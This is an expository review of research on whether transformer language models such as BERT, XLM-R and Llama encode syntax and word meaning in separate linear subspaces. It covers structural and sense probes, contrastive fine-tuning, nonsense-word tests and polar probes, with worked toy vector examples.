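# Separating syntactic and semantic information into distinct subspaces of transformer representations

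## What it means for syntax and meaning to occupy separate subspaces

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that turns each word of a text into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vector encodes both the word's grammatical role in the sentence and its meaning there. Since 2019, researchers have tried to split such vectors into a part that encodes syntax and a part that encodes meaning, and have studied how cleanly the two can be separated.

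Linguists in the generative tradition of Noam Chomsky hold that syntax is an autonomous system whose rules do not derive from meaning. Functionalist and construction-based linguists regard syntax and meaning as entangled. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) offers measurements on large language models as evidence relevant to this dispute.

### From words to vectors

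Much of the early work used BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector that combines a stored entry for the token with information about its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes a weight for every ordered pair of tokens and uses these weights to add information from the other tokens to each token's vector. The stored entry for "bark" is the same in a sentence about a dog as in one about a tree, but after a few layers the two vectors for "bark" differ because they include information from different surrounding words.

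The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers; the larger has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. A token's vector at a given layer is called its representation, or hidden state.

Studying a whole sentence requires first pooling its token vectors into one. For a two-token sentence with the vectors (5, 3, 4) and (1, 1, 0), averaging gives (3, 2, 2). Concatenating, or joining the vectors end to end, gives (5, 3, 4, 1, 1, 0). Keeping only the last token's vector gives (1, 1, 0). This last method is common for models that process text from left to right, because only the last token's vector can draw on the whole sentence.

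Concatenating token vectors preserves their order but averaging them does not, so an average keeps only the information about word order that the individual vectors already hold. Consistent with this, Acevedo and colleagues found that averaging weakened the similarity between sentences with the same structure and strengthened the similarity between paraphrases. Concatenation only allows comparisons between equal numbers of tokens, so they had to cut every sentence to its last six tokens for syntax and its last three for meaning. They also informally tried last-token vectors, which showed similar but weaker patterns.

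### Two things in one position

By 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning had trained a structural probe on BERT's word vectors. The probe is a linear map, trained so that the squared distance between two mapped vectors approximates the number of steps between the words in the sentence's parse tree. The positions of the vectors therefore seemed to represent grammar.

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, then found evidence that the position of a word's vector represents meaning as well. Their tool retrieves 1,000 sentences containing a chosen word from the introductions of Wikipedia articles, runs them through BERT and plots the word's vectors in two dimensions. The points for "die" formed separate clusters for three meanings, and within one cluster they were roughly ordered by the number of people dying.

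Coenen and colleagues called this a "seeming contradiction" and conjectured that the vector encodes both, "but in separate complementary subspaces". Their evidence was modest. A sense probe, a linear map trained to pull together uses of a word in the same sense and push apart uses in different senses, still worked with far fewer dimensions than the full vector. A short comparison in an appendix also suggested that this map and the structural probe pick out perpendicular directions.

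### Subspaces, projections and probes

The conjecture is a statement in linear algebra, and we can explain its terms with a vector of three numbers, h = (5, 3, 4).

A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can build by scaling and adding some chosen directions. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) generate the plane of all vectors of the form (a, b, 0). They are a basis of that plane, meaning a smallest set of directions that generates it, and because there are two of them the plane has dimension two. The directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) are another basis of the same plane, in which the vector (5, 3, 0) is four times the first direction plus the second. A subspace therefore need not align with the individual coordinates of the vector, which are the network's neurons, and a search for "syntax neurons" could find none in a network that has a syntax subspace.

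A projection is a linear map that keeps the part of a vector lying in a chosen subspace and drops the rest. Projecting h onto the plane gives (5, 3, 0) and drops (0, 0, 4). The null space of a linear map is the set of vectors it sends to zero, which for this projection is the line of all vectors (0, 0, c). Two vectors are orthogonal, or perpendicular, when their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, is zero. The line is the plane's orthogonal complement, the set of all vectors orthogonal to every vector in the plane.

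For a subspace with a single direction v, the projection of h is (h·v / v·v) v. With h = (5, 3, 4) and v = (1, −1, 0), the dot product h·v is 5 − 3 = 2 and v·v is 2, so the projection is v itself. Subtracting it from h leaves (4, 4, 4), which is perpendicular to v and so has no component in that direction. Most attempts to remove syntax or meaning from a representation are essentially this subtraction with more directions.

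Researchers learn these directions from data by training a probe, a small model that tries to recover a linguistic property from the representations while the language model stays frozen. The simplest probe is linear. It computes the dot product of h with a learned direction, sometimes with a constant added. A flexible probe can memorise its training data, so a good score alone does not prove that the representations encode the property.

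Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, checked for memorisation by also training probes on randomly generated trees. The correlation between predicted and true depth was 0.86 for real parse trees on unseen sentences, but only 0.14 for random trees, even on the training data, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the parse-tree result.

### What stands in for syntax and for meaning

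No study measures syntax or meaning as such. Each picks something that it can label or construct, and its results hold for that stand-in.

One common choice for syntax is the dependency tree, which links every word to the word it depends on, up to a root that is usually the main verb. In "The owner of the dog slept", the root is "slept", "owner" depends on "slept", and "dog" depends on "owner". The depth of "dog" is therefore two, and its distance from "slept" is two links.

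The other common choice is the part-of-speech template, the sequence of word classes in a sentence. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" have the same template, and Acevedo and colleagues call such a pair syntax twins. Templates are easier to identify reliably than parse trees, but they are coarser. "I ate the mango with a spoon" and "I liked the twist in the plot" also share a template, but "with a spoon" modifies the verb "ate", while "in the plot" modifies the noun "twist". Acevedo and colleagues checked samples of their templates by hand and judged that each tended to correspond to a single structure.

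The stand-ins for meaning differ more widely among themselves:

- Word senses are dictionary distinctions, such as that between "went" in "went to London" and "went" in "went prone". Coenen and colleagues took theirs from SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators have marked the sense of each word.
- Hypernymy is the relation between a word and a more general one, as between "dog" and "animal". WordNet, a lexical database of English, arranges nouns and verbs in trees of this kind, and Limisiewicz and Mareček trained probes to recover depths and distances in them.
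- Paraphrases keep the meaning of a sentence and change its wording, as when "We must carefully observe the rules" becomes "The rules must be followed with care".
- Translations keep the meaning and change nearly all the vocabulary. Acevedo and colleagues used six languages, among them Arabic, Chinese and Turkish.

A sense inventory concerns single words and a paraphrase concerns a whole sentence, so a subspace that captures one kind of meaning may miss the other. Paraphrases also often share many of their words, so a map trained on them can appear to capture meaning partly because it tracks vocabulary, as Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) acknowledge in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. Translations have less of this problem. Language models also wrote much of the test material in both of these 2026 studies, including the sentences that match another in structure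 but not in meaning.

### Three claims of increasing strength

"Separate subspaces" can mean at least three things. The weakest is readability, which means that one small subspace is enough to recover syntax and another is enough to recover meaning. Orthogonality adds that the two subspaces are perpendicular. Harmless removal adds that one can delete either kind of information and leave the other intact. The toy vector shows why each claim does not imply the next.

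In the earlier example, "The owner of the dog slept", the word "dog" has a parse depth of 2. We can represent its meaning by its depth in a small taxonomy that runs from thing through living thing and animal to dog, which is 3. A network could store the sum of the two depths in the first coordinate, the taxonomy depth in the second and something unrelated, here 4, in the third. The vector for "dog" would then be (5, 3, 4).

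A probe with direction (1, −1, 0) returns 5 − 3 = 2, the parse depth. A probe with direction (0, 1, 0) returns 3, the taxonomy depth. Both probes are right for every word, and if the three stored quantities vary freely, no other directions return the depths exactly. Readability holds as well as it can, since each property can be read exactly from one dimension. But the two directions lie on lines that meet at 45 degrees, so orthogonality fails. (Larger subspaces need several such angles, called principal angles.) As a result, deleting the meaning direction (0, 1, 0) also changes the syntax reading. The vector (5, 3, 4) becomes (5, 0, 4), and the syntax probe returns 5 instead of 2.

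Experiments on real models have provided evidence of orthogonality as well as readability. In BERT-large, Limisiewicz and Mareček first trained a separate probe for each linguistic property, each with its own rotation of the space, and found that between 19 and 263 of the 1,024 dimensions were enough. They then trained the probes jointly with one shared rotation so that they could compare the dimensions. In the 16th layer, the probes for dependency trees and WordNet trees used no dimensions in common. This supports orthogonality for these two stand-ins for syntax and lexical meaning. Limisiewicz and Mareček did not claim that syntactic and lexical information in BERT are uncorrelated, and they thought that differently annotated data might well reveal an overlap.

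Now suppose a second imaginary network has orthogonal subspaces, storing parse depth, taxonomy depth and the unrelated quantity in one coordinate each. It represents "dog" as (2, 3, 4). Deleting the syntax direction (1, 0, 0) gives (0, 3, 4), and the taxonomy depth is still 3. In general, projecting out one of two orthogonal subspaces never changes the projection onto the other. Removal can still do harm, for at least three reasons.

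Researchers do not know the true directions and have to estimate them. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) analyses an idealised space with two perpendicular axes, one for a person's profession and one for gender. It assumes that the gender axis alone separates the two genders perfectly. It proves that a probe for gender will tilt towards the profession axis even though it doesn't need to, if profession agrees with gender on the cases closest to the boundary. This happens because standard training favours the classifier with the widest gap between the two classes, and tilting widens the gap. Projecting out the tilted direction damages the profession information and can leave some gender information behind.

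Their example applies to any two properties that are correlated in the training data, even though it is not about language structure. Syntax and meaning are often correlated. For instance, grammatical subjects name living agents more often than objects do. In the toy space, suppose a classifier trained to tell shallow words from deep ones learns the direction (2, 1, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0). Removing that direction from (2, 3, 4) leaves (−0.8, 1.6, 4). The taxonomy coordinate has fallen from 3 to 1.6, and the first two coordinates now each hold a mixture of the two depths.

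Another reason is redundancy. If the third coordinate is always twice the parse depth, as it happens to be in (2, 3, 4), a new probe could still recover the parse depth from the third coordinate after the first is deleted.

The remaining reason is that meaning itself may depend on structure. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words in the same senses, so a network that doesn't represent which noun is the subject can't distinguish the two events. Acevedo and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for an asymmetry in their results. Removing their estimate of a sentence's meaning left its similarity to a sentence with the same syntax largely unchanged, while removing their estimate of its syntax noticeably reduced its similarity to a paraphrase.

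The ranking of the three claims assumes that removal means perpendicular projection, but other linear maps can also remove information. In the first imaginary network, where "dog" is (5, 3, 4), subtracting the parse depth from the first coordinate alone gives (3, 3, 4). The syntax probe now returns 0 and the meaning probe still returns 3, so removing syntax leaves the meaning reading unchanged even though the probe directions are 45 degrees apart. Saha and colleagues allow for maps of this kind when they look for separate subspaces.

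They take their standard for success from neuroscience. It is the double dissociation, in which removing part A harms function A but spares function B, and removing part B does the reverse. They applied the full test to small recurrent networks trained on cognitive tasks, but for language models they checked instead whether each subspace retrieves the right kind of neighbouring sentence. Acevedo and colleagues removed information from the vectors of language models, but they measured the effect on similarities and probes and did not intervene while a model was generating text. Neither study therefore tests the most important case, which is whether removing one subspace spares the other function when a language model's later layers have to work with what is left.

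## Projections that sharpen word-sense distinctions

If word senses occupy a small subspace of BERT's vectors, a linear map onto that subspace should discard most of each vector and leave the senses at least as easy to tell apart as before. Coenen and colleagues tested this with the sense probe on which they based their 2019 conjecture. Most later methods retrain the network, so their results are harder to interpret as evidence about the original vectors.

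### The sense probe

Coenen et al. first measured how well BERT-base separates word senses without a projection. For each sense of a word in SemCor, they averaged the vectors of its occurrences to get a centroid. They then assigned each test occurrence to the sense with the nearest centroid, or to the most common sense if the word did not appear in the training data. The SemCor training data contained 33,362 senses, and a separate test suite contained 3,669.

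This simple classifier reached an F1 score of 71.1, which beat the best published result at the time. F1 combines precision and recall, and because this classifier answers every case, its F1 equals the percentage of correct answers. Always choosing the most frequent sense scores 64.8, so BERT's vectors added about six points to a strong baseline. Accuracy rose steadily from the first layer to the last.

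The next step was to train a matrix B that maps each vector of 768 numbers to a vector of m numbers. The training used cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, was roughly

average cos(Bx, By) for uses x and y in different senses − average cos(Bx, By) for uses in the same sense.

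Only words with at least two senses, each occurring at least twice, are useful for this training, which left 8,542 senses.

With this loss alone, the trained matrix took clusters that were already well separated and moved them further apart. That lowers the loss but corrects no mistakes, because the nearest centroid stays the same. Coenen and colleagues therefore clamped the similarity terms to within 0.1 of their averages before training. If uses in different senses start with an average similarity of 0.6, for example, any similarity below 0.5 counts as 0.5, so moving a pair apart lowers the loss only while its similarity is above 0.5. They tried ranges from 0.05 to 0.2, and 0.1 worked best.

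As a control, they tested random matrices of the same shapes. The scores below are for BERT-base's final layer, and the last column is the difference between the previous two.

| Dimensions kept (m) | Trained map | Random map | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.26 | 70.74 | 0.52 |
| 512 | 71.52 | 70.51 | 1.01 |
| 256 | 71.29 | 69.92 | 1.37 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 | 1.65 |
| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 | 2.19 |
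| 32 | 68.01 | 64.62 | 3.39 |
| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 | 4.33 |

A trained projection to 128 dimensions, a sixth of the original number, does as well as the full vector. This is weak evidence that senses have a small subspace of their own, because a random projection to 128 dimensions loses only about a point and a half. Random projections to many dimensions roughly preserve the angles between vectors, so they preserve most of the information a nearest-centroid classifier uses.

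The last column is the better evidence. The trained map's advantage over the random map grows as the number of dimensions shrinks, so some directions matter more for senses than others. But with 16 dimensions, the trained map barely beats the most-frequent-sense baseline, and the random map falls below it. The sense information in these vectors seems to be concentrated in some directions but not confined to a few.

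The best trained map, chosen from seven sizes, improved on the untransformed final layer by only 0.4 points. The gains were much larger at earlier layers. A plausible reason is that early vectors already differ by sense, but other, larger differences dominate the angles between them, and a linear map can reduce those. The final layer would have less of this other variation to reduce.

### Two sentences with "went"

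Coenen and colleagues then asked how a word's vector changes when the context suggests the wrong sense. In one of their example sentences, a man "went to London and spent the winter talking to men of wealth", and SemCor labels "went" as moving from one place to another. In another, a man "went prone on his stomach", and SemCor labels "went" as entering a specified state.

For the first "went", the matching centroid is the average vector of all uses of "went" in the movement sense, and the opposing centroid is the average for the state sense. The team divided the vector's similarity to the matching centroid by its similarity to the opposing one, so a ratio above 1 means the vector is closer to the right sense. They computed this ratio for 25,096 pairs of sentences, first with each sentence alone and then with the two joined by "and".

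| | Similarity ratio, alone | Similarity ratio, joined | Wrong sense, alone | Wrong sense, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 1.43 | 1.28 | 2.43% | 8.23% |
| After the trained map | 1.88 | 1.58 | 2.27% | 7.31% |

Joining the sentences more than tripled the error rate. Adding a random sentence instead left the ratio unchanged, so extra length alone does not explain the effect. The team concluded that tokens absorb meaning indiscriminately from their neighbours, even across a change of topic.

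The trained map only slightly reduced the error added by joining, from 5.8 points to 5.0. The test pairs came from SemCor, as did the map's training data, so the improvement on new text could be even smaller. One should expect a small improvement if the map does isolate senses, because whatever the first "went" picks up from the second is itself information about a sense of "went". That information lies in the sense subspace, so a projection onto that subspace keeps it.

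However, the two uses in this example differ in grammar as well as in meaning. In the movement sense, a phrase naming a destination follows the verb ("to London"), while in the state sense an adjective follows it ("prone"). If most uses of the two senses follow this pattern, a map that detects the grammatical frame will separate them as well as one that detects meaning, and the loss will be equally low for both.

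Sentences that break the pattern could distinguish the two. "He went into a coma" describes entering a state but has a prepositional phrase, and "He went home" describes movement but has none. A map should place "went into a coma" near "went prone" if it follows meaning, and near "went to London" if it follows the frame. The 2019 experiments do not include such a test. The team's finding that the sense probe looks perpendicular to the structural probe is only partly reassuring, because the structural probe captures distances in the parse tree, not the type of phrase that follows a verb.

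### Retraining the network

Later work on word senses mostly fine-tuned the network's weights. A linear map on frozen vectors can only select and reweight what the vectors already contain. Fine-tuning can change how each layer combines a word with its context, so the new vectors may separate senses that no linear map could have separated in the old ones. So even if a fine-tuned model separates senses well, the original model may not have had a sense subspace.

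Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *MirrorWiC*, fine-tuned BERT and two similar models without any sense labels. They took 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia, chose a target word in each and duplicated the sentence. In the copy they could mask some words on either side of the target. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, so that the two vectors for the target came out slightly different. If x and x′ are these two vectors, the loss for the pair is

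−log [ exp(cos(x, x′)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(x, z)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over the other target occurrences z in the same training batch and τ is a constant, here 0.04. Training pulls x and x′ together and pushes x away from everything else. Methods of this kind are called contrastive.

The standard test for such models is Word-in-Context, a benchmark for detecting whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On its development set, fine-tuning raised BERT's accuracy from 68.5% to 71.9%. On the test set, the fine-tuned BERT scored 69.6%, slightly above the 69.0% of a BERT trained on labelled examples from the benchmark.

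Liu and colleagues argue that the training mostly exposes knowledge already present in BERT, since 10,000 unlabelled sentences were enough and more did not help. This is similar to the subspace conjecture. But some of the gain may come from better use of the space in general. Vectors from models like BERT tend to lie in a narrow cone, which makes even unrelated words look similar. Their measurements show that after fine-tuning, the vectors in the last four layers, which the loss acts on, spread out over more directions, and accuracy rose in those same layers.

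In the error analysis by Liu's team, fine-tuning changed BERT's answer on 94 development pairs, correcting 58 and introducing 36 errors. In 72 cases, the answer changed from "different meaning" to "same meaning". One of the new errors was on the pair "Ease the pain in your legs" and "The pain eased overnight". The benchmark labels these as different meanings of "ease", and the original BERT gave that answer. But both sentences describe pain becoming milder, and the clearest difference is that "pain" is the object of the verb in the first and its subject in the second. Liu's team thought the fine-tuned model's answer was acceptable. If sense labels follow grammatical distinctions like this one, a map trained on them has to keep some syntax to score well.

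### Learning from labelled pairs

*XL-LEXEME* (Cassotti, Siciliani and colleagues, 2023) used labelled data instead, fine-tuning XLM-R, a multilingual model related to BERT, on Word-in-Context pairs from many languages. Let δ be the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the two vectors in a pair. The loss is ½δ² for a pair with the same meaning and ½ max(0, m − δ)² for a pair with different meanings, where m is a fixed margin. A pair with different meanings therefore adds nothing to the loss once δ exceeds m. The clamp in the 2019 probe has a similar effect.

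XL-LEXEME is mainly used to detect words whose meanings have changed over time, by comparing a word's vectors from older and newer texts. *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change* (2024) found it consistently better than BERT and XLM-R at this task and close to GPT-4, a much larger model. *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2026) still describes its performance as state of the art. This performance does not seem to come from the variety of languages in its training data. In *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025), XLM-R was fine-tuned on English pairs alone, and its scores for change in English words correlated with human ratings at 0.772, compared with 0.757 for XL-LEXEME.

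Word-in-Context pairs always compare two uses of one word. *CALE* (Liétard and Loiseau, 2025) adds pairs of different words that can express the same concept, such as "distinguish" and "recognize". It builds the pairs from SemCor and reserves some words and concepts for testing, so a model cannot succeed by memorising them.

Their measurements show that a word's identity outweighs its meaning in the original XLM-R vectors. Two uses of one word in different senses were on average closer together (a cosine distance of 0.130) than two different words for the same concept (0.157). Fine-tuning reversed the order, with distances of 0.343 and 0.269 respectively. A map that sharpens senses therefore has to overcome the effect of word identity as well as any effect of syntax.

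Even after fine-tuning, the senses of a single word remained hard to separate. On test pairs with the same word, where guessing gives 50%, the best results were 59.6% for XLM-R, 62.4% for XL-LEXEME and 67.2% for CALE. Liétard and Loiseau also computed silhouette scores, which compare each vector's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. These scores are near 1 when clusters are well separated and near 0 when they overlap. XLM-R scored slightly below 0, and the best version of CALE scored 0.042.

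These numbers look much worse than the crisp clusters in the 2019 plots. One reason is that the plots showed a few words with clearly distinct meanings, while WordNet makes very fine distinctions. Labelling errors may be another. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that language models relabelled all 226,036 sense annotations in SemCor and disagreed with the original label in 21% of cases. The paper does not claim that all the disputed labels are wrong, but CALE and the 2019 probe were both trained on SemCor, so if some of those labels are errors, part of the apparent overlap between senses is noise.

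These results are also hard to interpret as facts about word vectors, because XL-LEXEME and CALE mark the target word with special tags and then average the final-layer vectors of every token in the sentence. This produces a sentence vector that training has focused on the target word.

### Where the sense directions lie

Two studies used linear methods to examine how fine-tuning affects the embedding space. *Investigating the Contextualised Word Embedding Dimensions* (Aida and Bollegala, 2024) compared XLM-R with XL-LEXEME using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the vectors vary along them. PCA uses no sense labels, so it finds directions that separate senses only if senses account for a large share of the variation.

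In XL-LEXEME, less than a tenth of the directions separated same-meaning from different-meaning pairs as well as the full vector did. In XLM-R, the full vector still performed slightly better. For changes in meaning over time, the top tenth of the directions matched the full vector in XL-LEXEME and outperformed it in XLM-R.

The paper draws two conflicting conclusions from this. Its abstract says that the original model has a few sense-change directions, which fine-tuning spreads across all dimensions, while its section on sentence pairs concludes that such directions emerge during fine-tuning. The pair results fit the second account better, but the results on change over time suggest that XLM-R already had some useful directions before fine-tuning. In either case, good performance from a tenth of the directions is not in itself surprising, because with the random maps of 2019, keeping 64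 random dimensions out of 768, about a twelfth, lowered BERT's performance by only three points.

The other study trained a linear map and left the encoder fixed, as the 2019 probe did, but its encoder was XL-LEXEME. In *A Semantic Distance Metric Learning approach for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Aida and Bollegala, 2024), the distance between two vectors x and y is

(x − y)ᵀ A (x − y),

where A is a trained matrix. A is positive definite, which means that this distance is positive whenever x and y differ. Any such matrix can be written as BᵀB, so the formula gives the ordinary squared distance between Bx and By. It is the same kind of distance as in the structural probe. Training keeps A close to a starting matrix while requiring same-meaning pairs to be closer than one bound and different-meaning pairs to be further apart than another.

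The gains were far larger than in 2019. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.3% on an English Word-in-Context test, and by 5.5 to 9.4 points on five further test sets in German, French, Italian and Russian. Fine-tuning had evidently left sense information in the vectors that plain cosine distance did not use. The result shows that some directions are more useful than others for telling senses apart, but it does not show how few would be enough, because A is a full-sized matrix that reweights all the dimensions and drops none.

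### Models that read from left to right

BERT and XLM-R are encoders, so each token's vector can draw on the words on both sides of it. Most large language models are decoders, which process text from left to right. Research on sense change has used decoders mainly for purposes other than supplying token vectors. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) describes studies that prompt a decoder to judge word senses, and others that generate example sentences with a decoder but still measure the change with an encoder.

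The 2019 method cannot be applied directly to a decoder. There, the vector for "went" is identical in "He went to London" and "He went prone", because the words that distinguish the two senses come later, so no projection can separate them. The sense has to be read from a later token, or the model has to be changed so that each token can attend to the words after it.

*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared two Llama decoders from 2023 with versions that had received extra training with attention in both directions, and with versions that had received contrastive training as well. One test used a probe to predict a property of one word in a five-word sentence, such as whether the subject is animate, from the vector of each word in turn. The original decoders did badly when the vector came from a word before the target. Two-way attention fixed this but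 weakened the use of earlier context, and contrastive training helped the models use both earlier and later context.

The original decoders did better on other tests, predicting human ratings of how concrete a word is in its context about as well as BERT did. Feng and colleagues took all their vectors from the final layer, which may understate what decoders represent. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) cites evidence that intermediate layers often provide better features. Feng and colleagues' main results also come from a nonlinear probe, so they do not show that the information lies in a linear subspace.

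Two 2026 studies found sense information in decoders without retraining them. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) splits a decoder's score for a word into contributions from many features. In Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, insect-related features contributed more to the score for "bug" in a text about insects, and software-related features contributed more in a text about programming. In three models, eight features per sense distinguished senses in new contexts better than a control with shuffled labels and kept much of the full set's accuracy.

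*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined individual neurons in two older decoders, GPT-2 and Pythia-1B. For each of 20 ambiguous words, it trained a linear classifier to predict the sense. In GPT-2, the quarter of neurons most selective for sense gave 89.8% accuracy, slightly better than the 88.3% from all neurons. The neurons that the study classed as "sense-blind" still gave 83.6%. As with the random maps of 2019, choosing the best directions helps, but the other directions also carry much of the information.

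## Projections that isolate syntactic structure

Coenen and colleagues modelled their sense probe on Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which learns from sentences with parse trees. A method from 2020 learns from sentences that have the same structure but different words, and needs no parse trees. Both this method and the structural probe start from the difference between the vectors of two words in the same sentence.

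### Turning vector distances into tree distances

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) trained a probe to reproduce the distances between words in a parse tree from a model's word vectors. These distances determine the tree, because two words at distance one are neighbours in it.

Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019) illustrates why distances in a syntax tree would be useful to a language model. The sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one without food. In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away.

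If h_i and h_j are the vectors of two words and B is a matrix with k rows, the probe's squared distance is

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j)).

This is the squared length of the difference vector after the map. Training looks for the B that minimises

Σ over sentences (1/n²) Σ over word pairs |d_T(i, j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)²|,

where n is the number of words in the sentence and d_T is the distance in the tree. A sentence has n² ordered pairs, so dividing by n² keeps long sentences from dominating. One matrix has to work for every sentence. It selects a subspace of at most k dimensions and stretches some directions within it, and any part of the difference that lies in its null space has no effect.

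Hewitt and Manning trained the probe on the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed newspaper text. For each test sentence, they connected the words into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance, known as the minimum spanning tree. They measured the share of true links that appeared in this tree, ignoring each link's direction and type, which is called the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS). They also measured the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

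Besides BERT, they tested ELMo, a slightly older language model built from recurrent networks, which read one word at a time.

| Vectors | Links recovered (UUAS) | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None: link each word to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| The same, passed through a random recurrent layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
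| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 |

Almost half of all links join adjacent words, so a score of 50% means very little. The random recurrent layer is the most informative comparison because it mixes in context without having learned anything about English. BERT-large scores more than 20 points higher, which is evidence that training gave the vectors this structure.

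A second matrix was trained so that the squared length of Bh approximates a word's depth. It correctly identified the root of the sentence in 90.1% of cases using layer 16 of BERT-large, compared with 64.4% using the random recurrent layer.

Hewitt and Manning also varied k and found that accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 dimensions in ELMo and both versions of BERT, although the full vectors have 768 or 1,024. They had no explanation for why all three models needed about the same number.

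### Why the distance is squared

The probe worked better with squared distances than with ordinary ones, and Hewitt and Manning left the reason open. Coenen and colleagues found a geometric explanation, which a four-word sentence can illustrate. In "Dogs often bark loudly", the other three words all depend on "bark". Put "bark" at the origin and give each link its own perpendicular direction:

- bark = (0, 0, 0)
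- dogs = (1, 0, 0)
- often = (0, 1, 0)
- loudly = (0, 0, 1)

The difference between "dogs" and "often" is (1, −1, 0), and its squared length is 2, which equals the number of links on the path between them through "bark". This works for any tree because, by Pythagoras' theorem, the ends of a path of m perpendicular unit steps are separated by a squared distance of m. If we add "very" before "loudly", it is one step from "loudly" in a fourth direction, and its squared distance from "dogs" is 3, matching the three links between them.

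Ordinary distance can't represent even the four-word tree. "Dogs" and "often" would have to be two units apart, with "bark" one unit from each, which puts "bark" exactly halfway between them. "Bark" would also have to be exactly halfway between "dogs" and "loudly". "Often" and "loudly" would then be at the same point, 0 units apart instead of 2.

A sentence of n words needs n − 1 perpendicular directions, so 64 dimensions have room for sentences of up to 65 words. It is harder to ensure that no two links in a sentence use the same direction. Coenen and colleagues point out that choosing directions at random would nearly solve this, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. A network could then place each word one random step from the word it depends on, without regard to the rest of the tree. The squared distances would be right on average, and a standard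 calculation puts the typical error in 128 dimensions at about an eighth of the distance.

BERT only approximates this ideal. In the probe's space, the average squared length of a link should be 1, but it ranged from about 1.2 for some grammatical relations, such as a verb and its particle, to about 2.5 for others, such as a verb and its passive auxiliary. Coenen and colleagues took these systematic differences as a sign that BERT's syntax has a quantitative aspect that dependency grammar lacks.

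### Testing the probe on nonsense words

The structural probe's training does not discourage it from using meaning. The map it learns could place "dogs" near "bark" because the words are related in meaning, and on ordinary text this would usually give the right syntactic link.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested for this with Jabberwocky sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of an English treebank with English-looking invented words, wherever they had one of the right grammatical form. "The dog chased the cat" might become "The plim crunted the dask". The parse tree stays the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax should score as well as before.

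They trained two probes, the structural probe and the perceptron probe, on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT). The perceptron probe learns the same kind of distance as the structural probe but is trained directly to produce a correct spanning tree.

All the scores fell, and UUAS with the perceptron probe dropped by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a probe on context-free word vectors with position information.

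Hall Maudslay and Cotterell evaluated the structural probe with the distance correlation. Their baseline ignored the words and, for most sentence lengths, built a tree from the most common links at that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

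So up to half of BERT's advantage on this measure, and up to three quarters of RoBERTa's, may have come from meaning. These are probably overestimates, because replacing real words with invented ones also removes grammatical information, such as the fact that "put" needs an object and a place. Models also tend to split unfamiliar words into several tokens, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell represented each split word by only its first token.

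They also declined to conclude that the models lack syntax, since the probes could be at fault. A fairer test would train the probes on nonsense sentences too, but they had too few invented words to do this.

They also cautioned that even a perfect score would recover only trees without directions or labels, which leave out much of syntax. Five words allow only 125 such trees, and some are far more common than others. Adding directions and relation types raises the number to just over a billion.

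### Adding the type of relation

"The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same tree distances, because both nouns are one link from the verb in each sentence. The structural probe therefore does not distinguish subject from object.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, extended the probe to cover this. Their polar probe is still a single linear map, and the length of a mapped difference still represents tree distance. Its direction now represents the type of relation. If s and s′ are the difference vectors of two linked word pairs, the training loss is

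distance loss + 10 × average of (cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²,

where t is 1 if the two links have the same type and 0 if they do not. All subject links should then point one way and all object links another, at right angles. To classify a new link, the probe compares it with the average direction for each type. Whether it points along or against that direction indicates which word depends on which.

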